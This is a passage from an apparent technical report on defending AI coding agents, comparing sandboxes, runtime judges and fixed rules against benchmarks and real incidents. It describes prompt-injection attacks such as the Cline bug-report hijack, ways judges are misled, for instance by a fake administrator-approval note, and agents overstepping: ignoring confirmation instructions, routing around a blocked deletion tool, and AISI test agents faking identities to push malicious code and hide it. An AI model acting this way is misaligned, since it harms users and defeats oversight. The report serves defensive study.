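A check can also be absent without the operator noticing. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If the user turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can request a retry outside it, which an existing allow rule may approve without a prompt. Anthropic provides settings that forbid these retries and make Claude Code exit if the sandbox cannot start. Microsoft's toolkit refuses an action if an error occurs while it evaluates the policy, but allows every action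 if no policy is loaded.

As with configuration rules, trying an action that is forbidden but harmless can reveal many of these problems, and the test is worth repeating after each update. It would probably have revealed the flaw that turned a total network block into open access, but not one that depended on an unusual link or server name.

### Runtime checks need patches too

A runtime check is software, so it has its own exposure window. An operator may leave a harness unpatched for a while because a sandbox limits the damage, but this is safe only if the sandbox is up to date. In Claude Code, one update covers both the harness and the sandbox, so an operator who stays on an old version to avoid disruption keeps the old flaws in both.

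Patching once is not enough either. Version 2.1.64 fixed the link flaw but still had the folder confusion, which affected every version from 2.1.38 until 2.1.163. A user who stopped updating at 2.1.64 would have remained vulnerable to a sandbox escape. Claude Code's standard automatic updates delivered both fixes.

Operators cannot rely on advisories to learn when a check needs an update. The hostname flaw had no CVE number, so anyone tracking CVEs would have missed it. The earlier flaw that disabled the network block had one, but Anthropic assigned it to a software library inside Claude Code rather than to Claude Code itself. SecurityWeek quotes Guan's complaint that most users have never heard of this library. For a component as important as a sandbox, installing every update promptly is safer than waiting for an advisory.

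### What makes a check independent

A runtime check is most useful when whatever defeats the harness does not also defeat the check. This requires some separation between the two, and running the check as a separate program provides only part of it.

**Running the check in a separate process** prevents a defect or malicious plug-in in the harness from altering the check's memory. A policy engine loaded into the agent's own program lacks this protection. Microsoft therefore describes its toolkit as "application-layer middleware" and recommends adding containers and network controls underneath. The operating system must also prevent the agent from stopping or replacing the check. In Claude Cowork, two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

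A runtime check also depends on the part of the system that decides whether to apply it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive hidden instruction or a tired user could lead that process to run a command unsandboxed. The first version of Cowork ran the agent's main loop inside a virtual machine and had no such process, so it could not grant exceptions. But it stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the main loop outside the virtual machine and kept the code that the agent runs inside it.

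**Separate credentials** stop the agent from going around the check. If the agent holds a key that a tool server accepts directly, it can bypass the gateway, so the gateway should hold the key instead. Claude Code's sandbox offers a version of this. Commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real credential only in requests to approved servers. This option requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, a feature Anthropic still labels experimental.

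**Separate configuration** means the agent cannot rewrite the rules that apply to it. Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from changing the harness's settings files, unless the user turns off file isolation. ActPlane loads its main rules before the agent starts. The agent can later add stricter rules for itself or for agents it starts, but the kernel rejects changes that would weaken the original rules. The source of the rules also needs protection. In one of ActPlane's tests, a language model wrote the rules from the task description alone, before any untrusted content could influence it.

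**A separate supplier** makes it less likely that the same mistake affects both the harness and the check. Anthropic supplies Claude Code's model, harness and sandbox, so a mistaken assumption or a delayed fix could affect all three. Another company's product could still contain the same code, because Anthropic publishes its sandbox library as open source. A second supplier also adds software that may have its own flaws and needs its own updates. A well-tested operating system feature may be a better second layer than a new product from another company.

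Separating a check from the agent can limit the information available to the check. Anthropic's servers were well separated from Claude Cowork but could not identify which requests came from it. Some companies also found that the virtual machine containing Cowork kept out the security software that normally monitors their computers. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but says this is not equivalent to live monitoring.

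## How often do runtime checks decide rightly, and what do they cost?

A runtime check can still miss a harmful action that reaches it, or block a harmless one. The two error rates have to be considered together, because a check that blocked every action would never miss a harmful one.

### Fixed rules and model-based judges

A fixed rule tests a condition that ordinary software can compute, such as whether a file is on a list of secrets. A model-based judge is a language model that reads a proposed action and gives a verdict.

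| | Fixed rule | Model-based judge |
|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Facts about an action, such as its destination or the source of its data | Whether an action fits what the user asked for |
| How it errs | The same way every time, often in cases its author did not foresee | Sometimes differently on the same action, and an attacker's wording can mislead it |
| Who writes the policy | Somebody who knows the tools and the task | Usually the vendor, in ordinary language that operators can extend |

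Good fixed rules take a long time to write. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) notes that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to develop. Researchers now draft rules with language models and use other software to check them for gaps.

### Fixed rules on benchmark attacks

The ActGov system (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each tool call to a fixed set of facts, such as whether an email address came from the user or from an untrusted web page. A language model supplies the facts that require reading, and ordinary software applies rules to them. A model drafts these rules before deployment, a solver searches for any combination of facts that would break a stated safety requirement, and a person reviews the result.

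The table shows how ActGov performed on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which the agent often has to learn from outside content what to do next. The agents ran DeepSeek-v4-pro. The rules were built using half of the attack cases and tested on the other half. "Tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
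|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| DRIFT | 79.6% | 6.3% | 30.0% | 3.9% |
| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ACE | 8.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On AgentDojo, Progent completed more tasks than ActGov and stopped nearly as many attacks. ActGov had the advantage on AgentDyn, where it cut successful attacks from about 24 in 280 to 2, but the agent completed 36 of the 60 ordinary tasks instead of 46. Agents running three other models lost at most two tasks. CaMeL and ACE make a plan before reading outside content, an approach poorly suited to AgentDyn. Zhang and colleagues also adapted CaMeL to their own set-up, which may have lowered its scores.

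ActGov's rules worked poorly on unfamiliar tasks. With rules built for AgentDojo, the agent completed only 10% of the tasks on AgentDyn, though no attack succeeded. An operator would therefore need examples of the agent's actual work to write usable rules.

Tether checks what a command does rather than how it is worded. It runs each shell command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back outgoing requests and records which files the command uses. If the rules permit everything the command did, Tether keeps the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both. Suppose an agent uploads a status report, copies a confidential inventory into the report and then repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload but refuses the second, because the report received the inventory's "sensitive" label when the agent copied the inventory into it.

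Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of coding agents from two benchmarks. They compared Tether with an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model-based judge reviews actions.

| Check | Attack sessions missed | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 0 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 29 of 344 (8.4%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
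| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 37 of 344 (10.8%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The comparison favours Tether because it includes only sessions that Tether can fully trace. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of the sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would need a judge to read the content, for example to recognise malicious code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. The researchers also refined Tether's policy by running it on benchmark sessions, so it may do worse on new ones. However, some of its 74 false blocks were reasonable, because in 50 of them the agent had edited a protected file when the task did not ask for it.

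### How a refusal can rescue a task

A check can also increase the number of tasks an agent completes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested a customer-service agent for a simulated airline. The airline's tools carry out any properly formed request, even if company policy forbids it. If the agent cancels a ticket that isn't eligible, the tool reports success and the agent carries on, but the task has already failed. In 78% of failed attempts, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

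The researchers added four gates, small programs that read the database before the agent changes it. One gate refuses requests to cancel tickets that don't qualify and gives the reason, so the agent can still look for a permitted solution. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 42.0% of 250 attempts with the gates and 29.6% without them. In a repeat with 750 attempts, the rates were 43.1% and 30.8%. In the first test, 25 of the 31 additional successes came from tasks in which a gate refused something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

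All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 were wrong. Operators have to check each rule separately, because software applies even a mistaken rule consistently. Correct refusals did not always help. In one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

The newer GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, although Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once. Gates produced no such gain in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests. The researchers developed the airline gates on the same tasks they used to test them, and did not check whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well. Part of the gain may also come from the explanations that accompany refusals.

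### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode has been the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project folder without the judge's approval, but most shell commands and web requests require it. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content of files and web pages, so persuasive text in them cannot influence it directly.

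A fast filter first answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model examines the action again and reasons step by step. Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| | False blocks in 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses in 52 real cases of overreach | Misses in 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
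| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% represents about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

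Anthropic later reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study of paid testers, who had approved most of them. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, inserted attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the judge more information, such as whether a repository was public, the judge missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. It also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic.

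An independent test produced a much worse result. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, which led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe ones, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were file edits that never reached the judge. The requests also left unclear what the user had authorised, and Anthropic had found the judge weak in such cases. The 81.0% therefore measures performance on hard cases rather than in ordinary use.

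### When harmful actions are rare

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. A judge with 10% misses and 5% false blocks stops 9 of the harmful actions and about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones:

share of blocks that are mistaken = 500 ÷ (500 + 9) ≈ 98%

The judge decides correctly about 95% of the time, but nearly all of its blocks are mistakes because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones. If each block leads to a request for human approval, the requests add to approval fatigue.

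A narrower trigger sends fewer harmless actions to the judge. Suppose a simple rule selects only actions that delete data or send it out, and this picks 500 of the 10,000 actions, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones. The same judge then stops about 8 harmful actions and 25 harmless ones. About 75% of its blocks are still mistaken, but the agent loses far less work. However, one harmful action never reaches the judge, as happened with the file edits in the test by Ji and colleagues.

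A fast first filter reduces the number of actions that need slower, more careful review. At Anthropic's published rates for auto mode and overreach, the filter would flag about 850 harmless actions and 9 harmful ones. The slower stage would review only these, and would release one harmful action and all but about 40 of the harmless ones. About 83% of the actions still blocked would be harmless. The slower stage cannot catch harmful actions that the filter lets through.

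The harm from a false block depends on what happens next. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way to do its task. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide, or stops if it is running unattended.

### Showing the judge what a command does

The same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on the script it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox without internet access before the judge decides whether to approve it. The judge receives a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any secrets the command read. If the judge refuses, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

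In October 2026, researchers compared Caper with six existing systems. In one test, the user asked the agent to run a project tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command.

| System | Basis for the decision | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
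| CARE | Fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | Request, command and history | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Request and command | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | Request and command | 67.6% | 0% |
| Auto mode | User's messages and tool calls | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | The agent reviews its own changes afterwards | 35.3% | Not applicable |
| Caper | Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

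Without the report, harm rose to 17.6%, and Caper's judge blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When a model predicted a command's effects instead of observing them, harm fell to 3.9%, but false blocks stayed at 61.8%. Observing the effects therefore helped mainly by showing the judge which commands were safe.

The differences were smaller on 682 more varied tasks. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. The agent safely completed 57.4% of tasks without approval, 44.0% with auto mode and 48.6% with Caper. Some of this drop in completed tasks was appropriate, because some of the requests were dangerous.

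Wu and colleagues designed the test with twins to hide the harm from systems that read only text, so it overstates how much they would miss in ordinary work. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its judge instead of an Anthropic model. Neither test included an attacker who adapted to Caper, for example with a tool that behaves well when it detects a sandbox.

### Ray's comparison of 23 judges

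Ray measured how well 23 models could separate 97 ordinary user requests from 35 attacker goals. Given one of each, the models rated the attacker's goal as riskier 66% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models were not consistently better.

When Ray set the judges' thresholds for a target of 5% misses, every judge had to block everything, because the test had too few attackers' goals to support a looser threshold. With a target of 10%, one judge, Gemma 2 9B, missed about 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests.

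Most of the judges were also easy to mislead. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. The other three, including two Claude 4.5 models, showed no clear change.

Telling judge models where an instruction came from helped a larger model far more often than a smaller one. Ray showed them pairs of identical actions, with the instruction attributed to the user in one version and to untrusted tool output in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the untrusted version as riskier in 116 of 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and rated both versions equally in the rest.

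Ray then used these two small models to check a working agent's actions in 949 AgentDojo runs per set-up:

| Judge | Actions blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, looser threshold | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, stricter threshold | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter judge stopped most attacks by blocking most actions. In one group of office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a judge, but the stricter judge still reduced completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. A stronger model might do better, but these results show why an attack success rate should be reported with the amount of work lost.

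Refusals also changed what the agent did next. When Ray repeated 389 of the runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter judge, and 5 succeeded only with it. The Tether comparison could not measure this effect because it replayed recorded sessions.

### Delay

Fixed rules add little delay if they only look up stored values. The airline gates read the database without calling a model, and ActGov's solver finishes before the agent starts. Tether is slower because it traces everything a command does. Sistla and colleagues found that their tracing tool noticeably slowed the experiments and suggest replacing it with a faster one.

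A model-based judge usually takes longer than a simple rule. Caper's judge took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, and the sandbox added about 0.5 seconds for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one, so approving 100 harmless commands would take about six minutes. Giving the judge the report of effects did not slow it down, and raised the model cost per task only from $0.017 to $0.019. Auto mode saves time by not checking routine edits and by using a filter that gives a one-word answer.

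### How hard the attackers tried

Most of these tests did not involve an attacker who was trying to defeat the particular check:

| Test | Who ran it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ActGov | Its developers | Fixed benchmark attacks |
| Tether | Its developers | Recorded attacks, plus a model told to get around the check |
| Airline gates | Their developers | None, apart from customers who lied |
| Caper | Its developers | Fixed benchmark tasks |
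| Auto mode, March figures | Anthropic | Real overreach and artificial data leaks |
| Auto mode, Apollo's attacks | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | Attacks designed to find the judge's weaknesses |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests | Independent researchers | None |
| 23 judges | Ray, who did not develop the judges | Fixed benchmark attacks and one fixed rewording |

In Tether's red-team test, a model told to get around the check in ten simple tasks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version. The researchers fixed the gaps the model found, and its success rate fell to zero by the third version. The test excluded actions that Tether was not designed to trace.

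Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode with 720 prompt injections, none of which succeeded. The testers had developed these attacks against an older model. Even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's newer models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a researcher who directly targeted Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in three of five runs with his main attack. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an attacker who studies auto mode can get past it.

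## Which defences would have stopped the incidents on record?

Seven documented incidents put real people and systems at risk, so they test the four defences in a way that benchmarks cannot. Nobody can rerun an incident with a different defence in place, so every judgement here is an inference. It assumes that the defence would have worked as designed and that the attacker would not have switched to another route.

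### An exploited defect in Langflow

Langflow is an open-source framework for building AI agents. A flaw in it, CVE-2026-33017, let anyone run code on a Langflow server without logging in. Particle.news' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow RCE to KEV, Sets April 8 Deadline* reports that attackers exploited the flaw about 20 hours after the advisory came out, although nobody had published a working attack. They stole files containing access keys.

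A patch would have removed the flaw, but few operators install one within 20 hours. If the fix came out with the advisory, at a random point in the update cycle, an operator who updates weekly would have had a 12% chance of installing it in time (20 of 168 hours), and one who updates daily an 83% chance (20 of 24). The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which then still set fixed deadlines, gave federal agencies until 8 April.

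At any time, an operator could have changed a setting to close the server to outside connections, which would have kept strangers away from the flaw whichever version the server ran. Short-lived keys with limited permissions would have made the stolen files less useful.

A runtime check on tool calls would have made no difference, because the attackers sent their requests straight to the server without going through the model. A sandbox around the server could have kept the attackers away from the rest of the machine, but not from the keys that Langflow was using.

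### Stolen release keys at Cline

The developers of Cline, a coding agent, used another agent to sort their bug reports, like the maintainer in the running example. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* describes how any GitHub user could start this second agent by filing a report, and how the agent could run shell commands and change files. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a report's title and have the agent carry them out. Khan (2026), who found the problem, writes in *Clinejection* that it lasted from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026.

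The agent had no access to the release keys (Willison, 2026), but this was not enough to protect them, because the agent shared stored build files with the workflows that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could tamper with those files to steal the keys from the nightly workflows, and Khan found that these keys could also publish the main product.

Cline's developers removed the sorting agent but did not revoke the exposed key, according to isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw*. On 17 February somebody used the key to publish an unauthorised version. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. The version stayed available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline reported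 no access to user data. The intruder could have used the same key to deliver malware, so the mild outcome was due more to the intruder's choice than to any defence.

Removing the agent worked like a patch. It happened eight days before the unauthorised release, but it could not help once somebody had the key. A configuration policy that limited the agent to reading reports and adding labels would have prevented the theft. Letting only maintainers start the agent would have helped less, since a maintainer could still have started it on the attacker's report.

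Restricting permissions would have prevented the attack only if the developers had traced access beyond the agent, to the shared files and the nightly keys. If the thief stole the key while the sorting agent was still running, a one-hour expiry would also have made it useless by 17 February.

A sandbox that stopped the agent from changing the shared files would also have blocked this route. A network filter might not have, because in the attack that Willison describes, the attacker's code came from GitHub, which the agent had to contact to do its job.

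### Two malicious components

In March 2026, seven months before the malicious release described earlier, attackers compromised LiteLLM for the first time. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and technology chief trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build pipeline (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version, so it ran one that attackers had tampered with. Trivy ran in the same environment as the steps that publish releases, so it could read the long-lived publishing keys stored there.

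On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The code collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) says they were available for three hours and downloaded nearly 47,000 times. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so there were probably fewer victims than downloads.

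People were exposed because they updated promptly. LiteLLM's official Docker image specified exact versions of its components, so its users were not affected, and waiting a day before updating would have protected other users too. After the attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned to add such a waiting period to their own pipeline. Patching could not undo the theft, and LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine.

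Rules in an agent's harness would have made no difference, because the package ran its own code without a tool call. Restricting permissions would have limited the theft to the credentials on that machine, though a program that connects to language models has to hold keys for them. The same defence would have done more at LiteLLM itself, because the attack would have failed at the start if the scanner had run in a separate environment that held no publishing keys.

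A network filter that allowed only approved addresses would have blocked the transfer. A policy engine inside the agent's process might have been disabled, because the malicious code could run in the same process. Traefik's *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026) concludes from the case that controls must operate outside the agent. However, Traefik sells gateways, and a gateway would also have missed this transfer unless the network blocked every route around it.

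The malicious OpenClaw skill described earlier was harder to stop because it led users to download and run the malware themselves. Suwansathit and colleagues found no program code in the skill's text or accompanying files, so scanning the registry for malicious code would not have caught it. OpenClaw did not check signatures on skills, but a valid signature would only have confirmed that the attacker wrote this one.

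Command rules, narrow credentials for the agent and runtime checks on its actions would have made no difference, because the user took the harmful action. A policy of loading only reviewed skills could have prevented the incident if the reviewer had questioned the required download.

Malicious skills often seem to rely on instructions rather than code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026) reports on 542,207 software components that the vendor Ox Security analysed between July and October. Among the skills Ox flagged, 26% contained hidden instructions or misleading tool descriptions, 44% told agents to send data out, and none ran code on installation.

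Staying on an old version protected some LiteLLM users, but it does not reliably protect against malicious tool servers. Ox found that 82% of these servers were already malicious in the first version it observed. Help Net Security describes an exception, postmark-mcp, whose author published 15 clean versions before adding a line of code that stole data.

### A deleted inbox and a wiped drive

The inbox deletion that Yan describes involved no attacker. The agent went ahead although its user, a safety director at Meta, had told it to confirm before acting. Agents break such instructions in more than one way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 38 of them the agent ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the model's context after the harness condensed a long session.

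A harness rule requiring approval for deletions would have worked despite both problems, as long as she refused the requests. A credential that did not permit deletion would have protected the emails even if she had approved. A runtime check could have limited the loss by stopping the agent after, say, ten deletions. A patch would not have helped, because the fault was in the model's behaviour, not in the code.

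In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the harness blocked an agent's built-in deletion tool, so the agent used the shell instead. It misplaced quotation marks in the command and wiped an entire drive. The configuration policy covered one way of deleting files but missed another, as many denylists do. An account or sandbox that let the agent change only the project's files would have protected the rest of the drive.

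That limit would not help with most of the cases in the collection. In 58% of the 207 reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack, the agent damaged or leaked files in the folder where it was supposed to work. The other 42% involved files outside the project. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully reverse the effects.

For damage inside the project, Zhong and colleagues propose a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to review. YoloFS would have saved the drive if the agent had been working through it, but it cannot undo the leak of a secret.

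### The AI Security Institute's exercise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it gave agents running on seven models a security puzzle in a simulated network. Each agent worked in a virtual machine with open internet access so it could download tools. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as it often does to measure a model's full ability.

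AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the change, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

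AISI had given the agents internet access, and they used it in ways that nobody intended. They did not escape the sandbox or try to. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. AISI does not know how far the agents believed that the people they were deceiving were part of the test.

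There was no software flaw to patch, though correcting the task description might have prevented some of the actions. Restricting permissions would have done little, because an operator cannot withhold an account that a public website gives to anyone who signs up. The agent did not need AISI to give it a GitHub account to post there. It created its own accounts and left instructions that later agents used to take them over.

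A network filter would have been the most effective defence, but it would have had to allow downloads from GitHub, a common source of tools, while blocking posts to it. A filter that approved the whole site would have let the agent post there. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind.

Checking the agents' actions as they happened could at least have shortened the episode, which began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

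*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) contrasts this case with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where isolation failed to contain OpenAI's agents.

### The judgements side by side

All the entries in this table are inferences about what would have happened, and most hold only if the operator had chosen the right limit in advance.

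| Incident | Kind of failure | Patch | Configuration policy | Permission restriction | Runtime enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Code defect | Prevents it if installed within about 20 hours | Prevents it if the server is closed to outsiders | Limits it | A sandbox limits it; a tool-call check makes no difference |
| Cline | Prompt injection | No difference once the key is stolen | Prevents it if the agent can only read and label reports | Prevents it if it also covers the shared files and nightly keys | Prevents it if a sandbox protects the shared files |
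| LiteLLM, for its users | Malicious component | No difference; immediate updating causes the exposure | No difference | Limits it | Prevents the theft if a filter allows only approved addresses |
| OpenClaw skill | Malicious component | No difference | Prevents it if a reviewer rejects the skill | No difference | No difference |
| Deleted inbox | Overreach | No difference | Prevents it if the user refuses the requests | Prevents it | A cap on deletions limits it |
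| Wiped drive | Error | No difference | No difference; the rule in place missed the shell | Prevents damage outside the project | Prevents damage outside the project |
| AISI exercise | Unsafe settings and overreach | No difference | Limits it if the task description is correct | Little difference | Prevents posts to GitHub if a filter permits only downloads |

Patches look weak here mainly because only one of the seven incidents began with a defect in an agent framework that a vendor could fix. They would look far better in a sample drawn from OpenClaw's 470 advisories.

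### How common injection attempts are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) contains the largest available count of injection attempts. Khodayari, Acharya and two colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million.

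The sites' own operators had placed 80.6% of these, often to confuse or detect automated visitors, and most were not attempts to hijack an agent for gain. When the researchers added results from two other search services, the most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers. Comments and other user posts, the route a stranger would take to reach the maintainer's agent, accounted for only 220.

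The injections rarely worked. In 5,200 trials, 13 models had to summarise pages that contained them. The models followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of cases when given plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the text kept the page's structure. These trials covered injections found on the web, which are mostly crude. A search for stock phrases also misses the persuasive, ordinary-looking text that OpenAI considers most effective, so the count probably leaves out the most dangerous attempts.

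Google found the 32% rise in malicious injections mentioned earlier, but judged most of them unsophisticated. It saw a few attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly by site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking, and little use of the stronger techniques researchers had published. The archive it searched leaves out most social media.

The security company Forcepoint found attempts with a clearer motive. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes one page with complete PayPal payment instructions for agents that can spend money, and another that steered agents towards a donation link. Neither company found a coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same wording on several sites and suspects that attackers share tools.

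The low average is little reassurance to an operator, because an attacker who wants a particular project's release keys will write to that project's agent directly. At Cline, any GitHub user could have done so by filing a single bug report.

### What the record leaves out

Attacks that a defence stops seldom become public, which distorts any judgement based on incidents. Suppose that 1,000 attacks reach agents behind a network filter and the filter stops 990. Only the other 10 can become public incidents, and in all 10 the filter will appear to have failed. To measure the filter's value, researchers would also need to know about the 990 stopped attacks, which operators rarely report and may not notice.

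The kind of report people collect also affects which failures look common. Help Net Security presents prompt injection as the cause of most agent security failures, citing a June 2026 report by OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. OWASP links injection to six of its ten risk categories, but this doesn't show how many incidents involved injection. Among the 290 reports about files, injection contributed to 21, while 130 involved the model simply choosing a wrong action.

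That collection has the opposite bias, because about 70% of its reports came from GitHub issues, where users describe damage they have noticed. A deleted folder is easier to notice than a copied password. In 8% of the cases where the user's awareness was known, the user never found out, and security researchers reported the incident. Injection therefore probably accounts for a larger share of incidents than 21 in 290, though nobody knows how much larger.

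For deliberate attacks, researchers' demonstrations outnumber observed cases. Novee's findings and most of the sandbox flaws described earlier became public because the people who found them reported them. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but the number of demonstrations depends on how many researchers are looking and which products have bug bounties.

Some real incidents also stay hidden until somebody looks for them. An alert about one run led AISI to examine all 122 runs, and it is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. An organisation with less detailed records could have the same problem and not find out.

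The table looks more useful in hindsight than it would have been before the incidents. For example, a reviewer in January 2026 could have checked Cline's sorting agent, found no release keys within its reach, and recorded the keys as safe.

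## How do the defences combine, and who has to operate them?

An extra layer of defence reduces risk sharply when it stops attacks that the other layers miss, but otherwise it adds little protection. Cline's developers kept the release keys away from the agent that sorted their bug reports, but an attacker could still reach the keys through shared build files. A second layer would have helped only if it had covered those files.

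### When layers multiply protection

Suppose three layers miss 10%, 20% and 30% of attacks. If they fail independently, an attack has to get past each of them in turn:

share that gets through = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks use a path that none of the layers covers. All of these succeed, along with 0.6% of the others:

share that gets through = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006 ≈ 0.056, or 5.6%

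About nine in ten successful attacks now use the uncovered path. A fourth layer that misses 10% of attacks on the covered paths would lower the total only to 5.1%. Closing half of the uncovered path would lower it to 3.1%, so the operator gains more by looking for uncovered paths than by adding another check to covered ones. Toyoda and colleagues found that, in agents, combining every check outside the kernel still leaves five of 15 paths uncovered.

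The layers may also fail together on the covered paths, because a skilled attacker is more likely to defeat all of them. In this invented example, the three layers have the same average miss rates as before, but one attack in ten is skilled:

| | Crude attacks missed | Skilled attacks missed | All attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Second layer | 15% | 65% | 20% |
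| Third layer | 25% | 75% | 30% |
| All three together | 0.2% | 26.8% | 2.85% |

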